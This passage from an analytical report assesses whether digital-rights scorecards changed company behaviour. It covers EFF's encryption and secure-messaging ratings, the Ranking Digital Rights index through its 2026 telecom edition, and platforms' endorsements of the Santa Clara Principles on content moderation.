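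EFF had no unrated group to compare with the companies it rated. It rated AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, but a year after the first chart it still couldn't determine whether they encrypted their data-centre links. The chart may have sped up the adoption of encryption at companies already worried about surveillance, but the evidence for that is the timing and EFF's own opinion.

### Testing the marks

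EFF based its marks on companies' survey answers, published reports and its own examination of their websites. It didn't say which evidence supported each mark, and outsiders soon found problems.

In *Debunking Google's HSTS claims*, a developer who later joined EFF described opening Google's home page in Firefox two days after the chart came out. The first connection was unencrypted, which exposed the search terms and some cookies, and Google never sent the instruction that HSTS depends on. Google had placed several of its sites on a list built into browsers, but Firefox ignored the entry for any site that didn't also send a valid instruction. Of the listed sites the developer tried, only Google's login site sent one. EFF later relabelled Google's HSTS entry as in progress for some sites but still listed Google among the companies with full marks.

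The developer also wondered what the mark for HTTPS meant, since Sonic had it although its home page didn't redirect visitors to the encrypted version. *Crypto scorecard released by EFF* (2013), a message on an internet engineers' mailing list, made a similar complaint about email. People can read their mail in a browser or fetch it with a mail program, and these use different connections. According to the message, Yahoo was one of several companies that required encryption on some of these connections and didn't allow it on others, a difference that a single mark couldn't show.

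### Google's count of encrypted mail

Google could measure STARTTLS use without asking anyone, because its servers can detect whether each message between Gmail and another provider travels over an encrypted connection. It published the results in June 2014. EFF averaged the figures for incoming and outgoing mail and calculated that the encrypted share had risen from 33% in December 2013 to 58%.

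Google's figures are better evidence of practice than the marks on EFF's chart, because a provider can't raise its percentage by announcing a plan. The rise also fits EFF's account, since several companies on its chart turned on STARTTLS in those months, but the total combines them with providers that EFF never rated. Google's publication of the figures can't have caused the rise, because the whole rise happened before then.

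Microsoft made the clearest change after Google published its figures. In June EFF still described Microsoft's STARTTLS deployment as in progress, and by 2 July Outlook.com supported it. But Microsoft had promised this in December, so Google's figures can at most have sped up the work. To test whether naming providers made them improve, researchers would need monthly figures for each named provider and for a control group that Google measured but didn't name.

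Google later applied the same approach to websites, and SC Magazine (2016) reported that the company had begun publishing weekly figures on its own use of HTTPS and was tracking other popular sites. The encrypted share of requests to Google's servers rose from 54% in February 2014 to 77% two years later. Frequent figures make it easier to see when a company changed course, but a company that grades itself and its competitors also chooses what to count. The mail figures, for example, treated strong and weak encryption alike, and EFF noted that some servers with STARTTLS still needed modern ciphers and forward secrecy.

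### The Secure Messaging Scorecard

For messaging apps, EFF wanted to grade the design of the software itself. It published EFF's *Secure Messaging Scorecard* in November 2014 with Julia Angwin of the news organisation ProPublica and Joseph Bonneau, a researcher at Princeton. They gave each tool a yes or no on seven criteria:

1. The tool encrypts messages on every link they travel over, apart from the provider's own network.
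2. It encrypts them end to end, which means that only the users hold the keys and the provider can't read the messages.
3. Users can verify whom they are talking to, for instance by comparing codes derived from their keys.
4. Someone who steals a user's keys can't read past messages.
5. The developer has published enough source code for outsiders to look for flaws and build a compatible version.
6. The developer has explained the cryptography in detail, including when it fails to protect users.
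7. A named team, independent of the main developers, has reviewed the design and the code within the past 12 months.

Help Net Security's *Which messaging technologies are actually secure?* counted 39 tools, six of which met every criterion: ChatSecure, Cryptocat, Silent Phone, Silent Text, TextSecure and Signal (which EFF rated together with RedPhone). Mxit and QQ met none, according to Digital Trends. Motherboard noted that nearly every tool passed the first criterion. Far fewer had forward secrecy. GeekWire reported that among mass-market chat and video services, only Apple's had it, and that Google's and Facebook's chat services encrypted messages only in transit.

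Several scores changed within days. EFF took away Skype's mark for end-to-end encryption. BlackBerry gained two marks for one product by telling EFF about a way to verify identities and about reviews by an internal security team. Viber gained one for an outside audit. The developers of Pidgin, a chat program, listed several audits but said they didn't know how thorough or complete these were, and EFF still awarded the mark. As with some of EFF's earlier stars, most of these marks were for work the developers had already done.

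### Equal marks for unequal protection

Critics objected that yes-or-no ratings hid differences in quality. For the third criterion, EFF checked only that a way to verify identities existed, not whether it was secure or whether ordinary people could use it. An audit received credit even if only a few specialists had spent a day on it, just as it would if they had spent a month, and developers didn't have to publish the results.

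Adding up the marks made the scorecard worse, because two tools could get the same total even if one provider could read its users' messages and the other couldn't. A tool without end-to-end encryption lost two marks, since the fourth criterion also required it, and could score at most five. A tool with end-to-end encryption could also score five if it kept its code private and had no audit. An EFF staff member gave a similar example in an interview for the book chapter *What is 'good' security?* and worried about users in Iraq, Syria and Egypt, whose safety can depend on their choice of app.

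EFF warned on the scorecard that the results weren't endorsements or guarantees, but many readers treated them as advice. In an online discussion quoted in the chapter, one security specialist argued that publishing no criteria would be better than endorsing unsafe tools.

### What developers did with the criteria

Musiani and Ermoshina (2017), in *What is a Good Secure Messaging Tool?*, studied how EFF chose its scorecard criteria and what followed. Their wider project included interviews with 53 developers, users and security trainers in several countries. For the scorecard, they relied mainly on three interviews with people at EFF, of 1 to 2.5 hours each, and also spoke twice with the makers of Wire, a messaging app.

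One EFF interviewee, who was coordinating a second version of the grid, said that it was originally meant to show developers what to add to "check all the boxes", and that it "backfired" when users began to choose apps by it. The person in charge of the first version, however, remembered aiming it at both developers and users. The EFF team also found that some companies had used the grid to their advantage by presenting a high score as a sign of legitimacy.

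This testimony is useful for understanding how companies used their scores, but it comes mostly from EFF, the scorecard's publisher, and three interviews there can't show how many developers added encryption or released code because of the criteria. The best-known improvement of the period came in April 2016, when WhatsApp made end-to-end encryption the default. Musiani and Ermoshina count this among the steps American companies took to win back users' trust after the Snowden leaks. The scorecard may have added to the pressure on WhatsApp, but it's hard to tell by how much.

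### Whether users understood it

A scorecard can work through customers only if they understand the grades and care about them. In *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools*, Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues tested whether people understand the grades, using interviews with 60 people in the UK. One of the researchers, Bonneau, had helped make the scorecard. The team held 10 open-ended interviews of about 35 minutes, then 50 more structured ones of about 90 minutes. Participants used cards with names and logos to rank the tools they had used from most to least secure. The interviewer then gave them a printed copy of the scorecard and ten minutes to explore it.

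No participant's ranking matched EFF's. Fifty-seven of the 60 couldn't tell end-to-end encryption from encryption between the user and the provider, and only one understood how to verify a contact's identity. Most believed that keeping a tool's design secret made it safer, so they saw published code, documentation and audits, which are three of EFF's seven criteria, as weaknesses. When they judged security for themselves, 40 relied on signs such as call quality.

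Two-thirds of the participants were students, and all the interviews took place in one country, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. The study tested how people read a scorecard a researcher had just handed them, so it couldn't show whether EFF's ratings had led anyone to switch apps. Other answers suggest switching would be rare, since 50 of the 60 participants said the tools they used most were the ones most of their contacts used. A developer with a poor score may therefore have had little reason to fear losing customers.

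### Why EFF withdrew the scorecard

In August 2016 EFF archived the *Secure Messaging Scorecard*. In a notice on the scorecard, EFF told readers not to judge any tool by it, because many had changed since the last update, some for the worse. EFF planned a new guide that would sort tools into groups, with a written explanation for each. The staff expected to leave the top group empty to show that no app was good enough yet. They also planned to drop the audit criterion and to stop relying on private emails from developers, which they had sometimes accepted as proof for the first version.

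EFF tested several drafts and gave up. It had concluded that it couldn't describe many popular apps consistently and completely while allowing for the different dangers their users face, since an app that suits one person could put another at risk. In 2018, citing criticism and a lengthy user study, EFF wrote that the scorecard format had "dangerously oversimplified" the question.

### What outsiders can grade

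Outsiders can test encryption wherever a company's server has to connect to someone else's machine. This covers HTTPS, HSTS, forward secrecy and STARTTLS. By 2014 website operators were using a public tool, the SSL Server Test, to find faults in their own encryption. Nobody outside a company can connect to the links between its data centres, and in November 2013 EFF couldn't determine whether 11 of the 18 companies it covered encrypted those links. Experts can inspect a messaging app if its developer publishes the code, but the work is slow. The person who ran the first scorecard estimated that auditing 40 tools would have taken a year, so EFF had to accept other people's word that an audit had happened.

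A criterion becomes a misleading target when companies can meet it without providing the protection it stands for. A mail provider appears in Google's figures as encrypting its mail only if it does so. But a company could earn a mark on "Encrypt the Web" with a plan, and an app developer could earn one by naming a reviewer, even if the review was superficial. Regular testing would remove much of this problem for features that outsiders can see, but it wouldn't reveal how well a company protects the data it stores. A mail provider can encrypt every message in transit and still keep readable copies on its servers, where hackers or courts can obtain them.

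## Repeated scores and company testimony: Ranking Digital Rights, 2015 to 2026

Ranking Digital Rights has graded large internet and telecommunications companies since November 2015, whereas EFF gave up its messaging scorecard in less than two years. Some company staff also say that the Ranking Digital Rights index led them to change a policy. In most editions, more companies improved than declined, but the gains were usually small. Since 2022, several of the highest-scoring companies have started to publish less.

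### From published policies to a percentage

To grade a company, researchers read its terms of service, privacy policies, transparency reports and other public documents. A second team checks their work, and Ranking Digital Rights' own staff settle disagreements and compare the marks across companies. Companies then comment on their draft results. The group announces a cut-off date for each edition well in advance, so a company that wants a better score knows by when it must publish a missing policy. For the telecom edition of June 2026, that date was 31 August 2025.

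Ranking Digital Rights grades the policies that apply in a company's home market. It grades Meta on its American privacy policy, and MTN, a mobile operator with customers in 16 markets in Africa and the Middle East, on the policies of MTN South Africa. In the group's *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026), executive director Jan Rydzak said that telecom companies are "consistently less transparent outside their home markets". A better score may therefore change little for most of a company's customers.

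One indicator covers network shutdowns, in which a government orders a telecom company to cut off internet access in an area, for instance to stifle a protest. Ranking Digital Rights' *F10. Network shutdown (telecommunications companies)* has eight elements. Here they are with marks for an invented company:

| What the company should disclose | What it discloses | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Why it may shut down service in an area | Clear reasons | 100 |
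| Why it may restrict particular applications | Clear reasons | 100 |
| How it responds to shutdown orders | A clear process | 100 |
| A commitment to push back on orders | A vague sentence | 50 |
| That it notifies affected users directly | Nothing | 0 |
| How many orders it receives | Nothing | 0 |
| Which legal authority issues them | Nothing | 0 |
| How many orders it complies with | Nothing | 0 |

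Its score on the indicator is

(100 + 100 + 100 + 50 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 8 = 43.75.

The company gets almost 44 points on this indicator without publishing any figures. If it published the number of orders it receives, that score would rise to 56.25, but its overall percentage would rise by only about 0.2 points. A company that obeyed every shutdown order could still get full marks, as long as it explained its process, promised to push back, told its users and published the numbers.

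### How many improved, and by how much

The first edition covered 16 companies. For the second, in March 2017, Ranking Digital Rights reworked its indicators and expanded the list to 22 companies (Ranking Digital Rights, 2025), so the two editions can be compared only roughly. The 2018 edition is much easier to compare with the second because it covered the same 22 companies on the same 35 indicators. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *2018 Corporate Accountability Index* (2018), 17 of the 22 "improved scores in at least one area". A year later, after minor changes to two indicators, 19 of 22 companies had made positive changes, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Impact*.

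A company doesn't have to do much to count as an improver on these terms. Suppose that each of the 35 indicators had a 5% chance of rising in any given year for reasons unrelated to the index, such as a routine rewrite of a privacy policy. (The 5% is invented, and the calculation treats the indicators as independent.) The chance that a company rises on at least one of them is

1 − 0.95³⁵ ≈ 0.83,

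so about 18 of 22 companies would improve somewhere even if nobody had ever graded them. The count also leaves out how many companies got worse somewhere.

The size of the changes is more informative. The percentages below come from four Ranking Digital Rights report cards: *Telefónica, S.A*, *Vodafone Group Plc*, *MTN Group Limited* and *Ooredoo Q.P.S.C*. In 2026 Telefónica ranked first among the telecom companies, MTN second, Vodafone fifth and Ooredoo last.

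| Company | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telefónica (Spain) | 33 | 41 | 57 | 49 | 57 | 57 |
| Vodafone (UK) | 48 | 52 | 52 | 42 | 41 | 39 |
| MTN (South Africa) | 15 | 16 | 16 | 23 | 34 | 42 |
| Ooredoo (Qatar) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Telefónica gained 24 points in two years, while Vodafone gained four, MTN one and Ooredoo none. The Qatari government owns most of Ooredoo, so the company may have little to fear from a foreign advocacy group, which could explain why bad grades did not shame it into improving. *Internet Companies Have More Work to Do on Privacy, Freedom of Expression* (Gross, 2018) reported that Google had the top score in 2018, with 63. Microsoft took first place in 2019, when few companies scored above 50 (Ranking Digital Rights, 2019).

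Rebecca MacKinnon, the group's founder, told DW Akademie (2018) that many of the changes at the 17 companies were "in direct response" to the previous year's evaluation. She also expected the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, to raise future scores. The law was about to take effect, she said, and every platform with users around the world was changing its policies because of it. Many of the disclosures it required were very similar to those her group looked for. The gains of 2019 therefore can't be credited to the index alone.

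The Global Network Initiative (GNI) offers another explanation, besides the ranking, for the telecom companies' changes. Its members made most of those changes in 2018. In GNI, companies, campaigners, academics and investors agree on how to handle government demands, and independent assessors periodically review the member companies. GNI's *2018 Corporate Accountability Index Highlights Good Practices by GNI Companies* (2018) points out that the index builds partly on GNI's own principles. Membership itself earns credit under two of the governance indicators. A telecom company that did what GNI asked would have gone up in the ranking even if its staff had never read the index.

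The 2020 edition added indicators on targeted advertising and algorithms. Telefónica's score fell eight points in that edition, although the company had carried out all three recommendations on its 2019 report card. MTN's score rose seven points on the same harder set of indicators, which makes its improvement more convincing than most.

### Big Tech in 2025

After the 2020 edition, Ranking Digital Rights graded platforms and telecom companies separately. The platform editions appeared in 2022 and April 2025. In its *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025), the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ran the index by then, described platforms as stagnating and in some cases retreating. Microsoft came first with 50%, the same score as in 2022. No platform had scored above 50% in three editions. Most companies improved a little, and two declined overall.

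X, formerly Twitter, fell from first place to seventh, the largest drop in the history of the index. Researchers had last graded it just before Elon Musk bought it. Its score fell most on governance, where it may have lost some points because it left the stock market and no longer has to report to public shareholders. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and the only other private company that the World Benchmarking Alliance singled out, was also weak on governance. It scored 11 there and 54 on freedom of expression, the highest of any company, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index*.

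Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent made the most progress. Ranking Digital Rights credited a regulatory crackdown by the Chinese government and pressure from international investors, rather than its own ranking. All three companies still published nothing about government demands for user data or censorship.

### Telecom companies in 2026

The June 2026 telecom edition was the first since 2022. Nine of the 12 companies improved, and Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026) puts the average score at 34, up from 29 in 2022. Orange gained the most, nearly nine points, after several years of stagnation.

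The three leaders of 2022, Telefónica, Vodafone and AT&T, all declined. Vodafone and AT&T lost about two points each. Telefónica's published percentage stayed at 57 because Ranking Digital Rights had re-graded some of its older disclosures, and the corrections happened to offset its decline. For some companies, Ranking Digital Rights also calculates an adjusted change that counts only changes in policy, not corrections or new guidance. That figure is better for research where it is available.

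Companies made most of their gains in governance. The Emirati operator e& rose by more than 20 points in that category and Ooredoo by more than 14. For the first time, all 12 companies disclosed some kind of human rights or risk assessment. Ranking Digital Rights has suggested the European sustainability directive as a possible cause. The directive emphasises board oversight and risk management, so gains in governance are roughly what one would expect from it.

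As a group, the companies were less transparent about shutdowns and censorship demands than they had been four years earlier. Ndiwalana reports in *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands* that only MTN, Telefónica and Telenor published how many shutdown orders they received. América Móvil rose to the top for explaining how it handles government demands but gave no figures on censorship requests. Companies tend to disclose the items in the upper rows of the shutdown table above, but not those in the lower rows.

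Some also stopped publishing information. Vodafone no longer gave the legal basis on which it might comply with a censorship demand. MTN dropped from its transparency report the number of demands to restrict accounts or intercept communications that it had complied with, even as its total score rose by eight points. Telecom companies need government licences to operate, and they argue that refusing orders would endanger their employees and equipment. That may explain why they obey, but Ndiwalana objects that it doesn't explain why they keep quiet about who gave an order or whether they told their users. Their silence matters more as internet shutdowns become more common. Access Now, an international digital-rights group, and its partners counted a record 313 in 2025.

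Telenor is one of five companies in the 2026 edition that promise to push back on government demands they consider inappropriate, but its conduct in Myanmar shows how little such a promise can guarantee. In 2026, Telenor admitted that it had given Myanmar's military rulers call logs and location data of suspected opponents after the 2021 coup. Activists say the handovers led to arrests and executions. Telenor made the admission in response to legal action in Norway, where it has its headquarters. Researchers could not have discovered the handovers by reading only company policies.

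### The long gaps between editions

Ranking Digital Rights published an edition every year from 2017 to 2019. The 2020 edition came out in February 2021, according to the organization's *Publications*. The last two editions were three years apart for platforms and four years apart for telecom companies, and the clearest retreats appeared after these gaps. This timing suggests, but does not prove, that companies relaxed when nobody was grading them.

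Vodafone's record offers some support for this. It led the index on data breaches for four editions in a row, as the only company with a comprehensive public policy for handling them. By 2026 that policy was out of date, and Vodafone no longer said explicitly that it would inform the authorities without undue delay. Expecting a new grade within a year or two would have given it a reason to keep the policy current.

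But most telecom companies improved over the same four years, including MTN and Orange. The companies that got worse had also been through other upheavals, such as Musk buying Twitter and the Saudi government buying a large stake in Telefónica in 2023. Telefónica had already left GNI in 2022, before the long gap between scorecards could have had much effect. Longer gaps also give companies more time to change in either direction, so a two-point loss over four years is a slower decline than it looks. With only two scores, nobody can tell whether Vodafone dropped a policy in the first year or the last, though old copies in web archives could show this.

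The publisher's finances probably contributed to the gaps. Each edition needs a team of researchers who read policies in many languages, and the group accepts no money from companies. Supporters set up a Dutch foundation for the project in 2017 and 2018, with a board and a bank account, but Ranking Digital Rights (2019) lists finding money for a director as the foundation's top priority for the year. New America, the American think tank that had hosted the project for a decade, transferred it to the World Benchmarking Alliance on 1 January 2024. In April 2026 the group became independent, with the nonprofit Superbloom Design as its fiscal sponsor.

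Ranking Digital Rights wrote in *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* that initiatives like its own were "struggling to stay alive" amid funding cuts and laws against advocacy groups. It also promised to talk to companies without helping them with "transparency washing". If scorecards work because companies expect to be graded again, a publisher that can't promise another edition loses some influence.

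### What company staff told an evaluator

In the summer of 2018, an independent evaluator surveyed and interviewed company staff about the index. Ranking Digital Rights reports that the evaluator spoke to 12 representatives and that eight confirmed their companies had made changes to better fit the index's indicators. Representatives of four companies outside the index said that it had influenced their policies or disclosures, or that they would probably use it within three years.

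A manager may know things that a score can't show, such as whether the lawyers consulted the indicators when they rewrote a policy, whether the company had already planned the change, and who on the staff opposed it. Researchers can also interview people at companies that the index doesn't grade to find out whether those companies copied its standards.

The group's summary doesn't name the evaluator or explain who commissioned the work or how the interviewees were chosen. If Ranking Digital Rights suggested the names, it would have suggested people who answered its emails, who likely valued the index. People who thought it a waste of time would also have been less willing to give an interview.

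Interviewees may also have given more favorable answers out of courtesy. The same group was going to grade many of their companies again within a year, and they risked nothing by saying its work had made a difference. Some may have had a personal interest in the ranking, because an employee in charge of human rights or sustainability has more influence inside a company if an outside ranking makes the subject important. One such manager, Geert Paemen, a sustainability director at Telefónica, said the group "helps us a lot in improving our policies and management systems", which may well be true.

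Eight of 12 is 67%, but the index covered 22 companies at the time. Even if all eight people worked for different ranked companies, only 36% of those companies are known to have changed anything because of the index. The others may have changed without telling the evaluator. The statement about the four unranked companies is weaker evidence still, because it combines past influence with plans for the next three years.

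The interviews still make it likely that the index changed some disclosures at some companies. It is hard to believe that all eight representatives invented a connection, and a lawyer drafting a policy would naturally consult a detailed list of indicators. But a change "to better align" with an indicator could be as small as a new sentence or as large as a new department.

### MTN and Telefónica

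MTN's first transparency report, which counted towards the 2020 edition, is better evidence than a general remark to an interviewer. MTN credited Ranking Digital Rights as a key provider of the reporting standards it followed in that document. MTN might have published a report anyway, but the index seems to have influenced its contents.

MTN's report showed that Iran was by far the largest source of government demands for user data in the company's markets. Ndiwalana recounts that MTN later replaced the report with an amended version that left out the Iranian figures. The company argues that its 49% stake in Irancell, its Iranian affiliate, gives it no influence over management decisions there. It has a point about control, since in January 2026 Iranian authorities dismissed Irancell's chief executive, without warning MTN, for being slow to carry out a shutdown order. But lack of control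 doesn't explain why MTN could publish the Iranian figures at first but not later.

MTN's score rose from 23 to 42 between the 2020 and 2026 editions. When it reached second place, MTN (2026) announced the result in a press release and credited the "deliberate steps" it had taken on governance and transparency. The press release suggests that companies care about ranking well, but it doesn't mention any policy that MTN adopted in order to rank well.

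The evidence from Telefónica is that its changes matched Ranking Digital Rights' recommendations. In 2019, Ranking Digital Rights made three recommendations, on security, the handling of user information and transparency reporting, and Telefónica had carried out all three by the 2020 edition. After the 2022 edition, it also followed advice to strengthen its security practices. It disclosed that it monitors employees' access to user data and promised not to sue people who report security flaws.

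This is more persuasive than a rising total, because the advice came first and was specific. But the group talks to companies while it grades them, so it may sometimes recommend a change that a company is already working on. Researchers could test the effect of the recommendations without finding any unscored companies by comparing, within each company, the elements that Ranking Digital Rights recommended with similar elements that it graded but didn't mention. If companies adopted the recommended ones far more often, a new law or a scandal would be an unlikely explanation, because either should affect both kinds.

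Other companies took much longer. Etisalat (now e&) and Ooredoo published privacy policies in time for the 2020 edition, after Ranking Digital Rights had complained for years that they had none. In 2018, MacKinnon had called publishing one "very low-hanging fruit". If the index did influence them, it took several editions to do so, even though many companies publish privacy policies routinely.

### Replies to Access Now

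After several editions, Access Now also pressed for change by writing to every ranked company to ask for a public response and specific improvements. Twelve of the 16 companies (75%) replied after the first edition, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Companies Respond to RDR's 2015 Corporate Accountability Index*, and many reported taking steps to improve. By October 2018, 12 of 22 companies (55%) had replied, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Companies respond to Corporate Accountability Index* (2018).

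Companies' interest then fell further. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Stepping up to the challenge* recorded replies from ten of 24 companies (42%) after the 2019 edition. For the 2020 edition, Access Now asked 26 companies to make at least one improvement each. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that only Verizon Media, Kakao and Vodafone replied by the deadline, and seven weeks later Access Now had replies from 11 companies (42%). In 2022, six of 14 platforms replied (43%), according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2022).

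The decline is approximate because the counts were taken at different lengths of time after the letters went out, and the list of companies changed. A reply is also easy to write and may describe things the company was already doing, while a company can follow a recommendation without answering the letter. Still, if companies had become more anxious about their grades, one would expect more of them to respond to a public request about those grades, but fewer did.

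### Investors, lawmakers and other graders

Forty-nine investors signed a statement welcoming the index as a way to judge technology companies' risks. According to New America's *Ranking Digital Rights Corporate Accountability Index*, the investors said they relied on the index when choosing investments and talking to companies. Ranking Digital Rights adds that the index informed decisions at the fund companies Domini and Calvert, and that Arjuna Capital cited its research in a shareholder resolution. Goldman Sachs and Fidelity asked for conversations and presentations.

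There is good evidence that investors use the index, but it is much less clear whether they have changed any company with it, because the group doesn't say how many shares anyone sold or whether a company adopted a policy after a vote. In January 2024 KLP, a Norwegian pension fund, sold its stake in Ooredoo over human rights and the energy transition. Ooredoo introduced its first group-wide human rights policy between the 2022 and 2026 editions of the index. The sale might have contributed to the policy, but KLP based its decision on human rights assessments and talks with advocacy groups, and there is no sign that a low score prompted the sale.

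Ranking Digital Rights' main example of its influence on lawmakers is a bill introduced in the New York City Council in September 2018. The bill would have stopped cable companies from refusing service to customers who didn't agree to the collection of their personal data. It drew partly on a study by the New School, a university in the city, which had assessed local internet providers using an adapted version of the index. An official in the mayor's technology office said the results provided "evidence and encouragement" for the legislation. The index's method was therefore useful to the city, though the published ranking of global companies played no direct part. But the bill was only introduced, which didn't oblige companies to change anything.

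Groups in other countries have also adapted the method. One of them, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, published grades for 13 telecom operators in six countries in June 2023, and reassessed the two remaining operators in Albania early in 2024. ONE Albania, newly formed by a merger, had improved slightly on two privacy indicators, though its wording was still superficial. Neither ONE Albania nor Vodafone Albania disclosed how it responded to government demands to block content, or published any figures on those demands.

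## Pledges checked against practice: the Santa Clara Principles

In May 2018, a coalition of advocates and academics published the Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation, a standard for platforms that remove their users' posts. The principles became a scorecard only when others checked named companies against them. In 2019, EFF, which had helped write the principles, began giving companies a star for endorsing them. Twelve platforms endorsed them, so outsiders can compare those platforms' pledges with what they did afterward.

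### Numbers, notice and appeal

Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts break a platform's rules and what to do about them. The 2018 text, which EFF's *Santa Clara Principles Open Consultation Report* (2021) reprints, has three parts.

Under "Numbers", a company should publish how many posts and accounts were flagged as possible violations of its rules, and how many posts it removed and accounts it suspended for breaking them. It should break down both sets of figures by rule, format of the post, source of the flag and, where apparent, the location of the flaggers and affected users. It should publish the figures regularly, ideally every quarter, in a machine-readable format.

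Under "Notice", the company should tell each affected user why it acted. It must say which post broke which specific clause, how it found the post and how to appeal. If a government flagged the post, the company should say so unless the law forbids it. Users must still be able to read the notice after losing their accounts.

Under the "Appeal" principle, someone who had no part in the first decision should review it. The user can submit more information, and the company has to explain the result.

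A company can meet the principle on numbers by publishing figures it may already have. The principles on notice and appeal require a change in practice, because the company has to write to every affected user and pay people to reconsider decisions. Compliance with these two is also harder to check from outside.

### EFF's content-removal editions, 2018 and 2019

The 2018 edition of *Who Has Your Back?* covered 16 platforms and app stores. EFF gave a star for each of five criteria:

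- publishing figures on government requests to remove posts as illegal
- publishing figures on government requests that cite the platform's own rules
- promising to notify users of every removal and suspension
- offering an appeal
- limiting removals under a country's law to that country

Apple's App Store, Google Play and YouTube earned all five stars. Facebook and Instagram earned one each, and the video sites Dailymotion and Vimeo earned none.

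In 2019 EFF dropped the last criterion and added two, for publishing the number of appeals and for publicly supporting the Santa Clara Principles. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, replaced Google+ on the scorecard. Only Reddit earned all six stars.

Fifteen platforms appeared in both editions, and four criteria stayed roughly the same. Counting the stars in EFF's company entries gives this comparison:

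| Of the same 15 platforms | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Report government requests based on law | 9 | 9 |
| Report government requests based on platform rules | 7 | 8 |
| Promise notice of every removal | 3 | 3 |
| Allow appeals | 10 | 10 |
| Total stars | 29 | 30 |

The platforms made a net gain of only one star, with five stars gained and four lost. Pinterest gained two stars, and Facebook, Reddit and Snap gained one each. Tumblr lost two, while Google Play and YouTube each lost the star for notice. Tumblr's losses came at least partly from stricter criteria. EFF now wanted separate figures for each product and for legal requests and requests based on platform rules, and Tumblr's parent company provided neither breakdown. The net gain therefore probably understates how much the platforms improved.

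Reddit's record fits the idea that a scorecard can serve as a checklist. In 2018 it missed only the star for notice, because it promised to notify users only when it suspended their accounts and didn't promise to give a reason. A year later it had fixed both problems.

Facebook also earned the star for notice, after extending a promise that had covered only nudity, hate speech and graphic violence. EFF had singled the company out for criticism in 2018. Later that year, a coalition wrote to Mark Zuckerberg demanding appeals for every kind of removal, and EFF credits the letter with part of the expansion that followed. But Facebook had announced in April 2018 that it was expanding appeals, a month before the coalition published its principles, so at least some of the change was already under way.

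GitHub's case is harder to interpret. *Learning from EFF's report on censorship and online platforms* (2018), a post on GitHub's blog, discussed EFF's scorecard before EFF had ever rated the company, which shows that unrated companies read scorecards. GitHub then entered the 2019 edition with five stars. However, EFF based the stars for notice and appeals largely on a submission that GitHub had made to a United Nations expert by the end of May 2018, about when the first content-removal edition appeared, so GitHub probably had these policies regardless of the scorecard.

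### Twelve endorsements

A company only had to say publicly that it supported the Santa Clara Principles to earn the star for them. EFF stated that the star "does not require the service provider to meet the principles". Twelve of the 16 platforms earned it: Apple's App Store, Facebook, GitHub, Google Play, Instagram, LinkedIn, Medium, Reddit, Snap, Tumblr, Twitter and YouTube.

EFF later credited its scorecard with obtaining these endorsements, and Tumblr's case supports the claim. EFF awarded the star before Tumblr had posted its statement, which it planned to do within weeks. This is some of the clearest evidence that EFF's ratings influenced a company, but the result was a short statement on a staff blog.

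The companies also promised very little in their statements. The 12 endorsements came from ten statements, because Facebook's also covered Instagram and Google's covered both of its platforms. Nine expressed support for the "spirit" of the principles, and three of those, from Apple, Medium and Reddit, called the principles a "starting point" for further discussion. The tenth, from LinkedIn, supported "shared transparency goals" like those in the principles. GitHub made the strongest commitment, saying it was working to align its practices with the principles as much as possible. The wording is so similar that the companies may have worked from a common draft.

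EFF's other stars show how far the 12 endorsers were from following the principles at the time. Nine met EFF's criterion for appeals and four met its criterion for notice, but only Apple, GitHub and Reddit met both. Instagram's only star was for endorsing the principles. Snap had no published appeals process, and LinkedIn warned users that they "may not receive a notification" if it removed a post worldwide for breaking its rules.

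By December 2021 the coalition had concluded that only Reddit had fully implemented the principles and that Facebook, YouTube and Twitter fell significantly short. The Santa Clara Principles' *Toolkit for Social Media Companies* says that many platforms "endorsed or committed to abiding by" the principles but very few followed through. This criticism of their conduct is fair, but most of these companies had never promised to follow the principles.

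Reddit provides the best evidence that the principles changed anything, because it linked a specific disclosure to them at the time. In its transparency report for 2018, Reddit announced new figures on posts removed for breaking its rules and said they would help bring it into line with the principles.

### The second edition

The coalition revised the principles after a consultation that drew nearly 30 detailed submissions from about 18 countries. It published the second edition on 8 December 2021.

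The new text covers any action a company takes against a post or account for breaking its rules, including downranking, which makes a post less visible without removing it. It also covers paid content such as targeted advertising, according to Rogoff and Maréchal in *Santa Clara Principles 2.0*. They worked for Ranking Digital Rights, which had argued for this extension and whose scorecard already had indicators on advertising, so here a scorecard influenced a standard. The coalition left out recommendations and autocomplete because companies make those choices too often for the rules to be workable.

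The second edition adds five general principles before the original three. They concern human rights and due process, clear rules, moderators' knowledge of local languages and cultures, openness about government involvement, and the reliability of the systems that make decisions. The edition also expands the list of figures companies should publish to include the number of appeals and their outcomes, the number of posts they restored without an appeal, and much more about government requests.

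The coalition worried that only the richest companies could afford all this, so it stopped describing the principles as minimum requirements and began calling them a standard that some services will exceed and some small ones can't yet meet. This makes sense for a start-up, but it makes grading harder, because a company can answer a bad mark by saying it isn't mature enough. To prevent this, the toolkit calls for platforms to provide road maps with target dates and progress reports twice a year. A company that can't yet follow a principle should explain why and estimate when it will.

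### Thirteen transparency reports

Urman and Makhortykh (2023), in *How transparent are transparency reports*, used the second edition much like a scorecard. They checked 13 transparency reports from ten large companies for each figure on the coalition's list, noting whether the report gave it in full, in part or not at all. They started with the latest reports available in November 2021 and added those published by August 2022. They left out platforms without any report, such as Telegram and Quora, so the sample is more transparent than the industry as a whole.

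None of the 13 reports met the full list. Companies did best at reporting government requests. Every report except that of Twitch, Amazon's video-streaming service, gave the number of requests by country, though Amazon's own report covered only requests for user data. Companies did worse at reporting their own decisions. Only Snapchat fully met the item on posts removed and accounts suspended, which required breakdowns by country and by rule. Eight reports had no information on the total number of appeals. None gave the number of flags from bots, which people can use to get someone else's posts removed.

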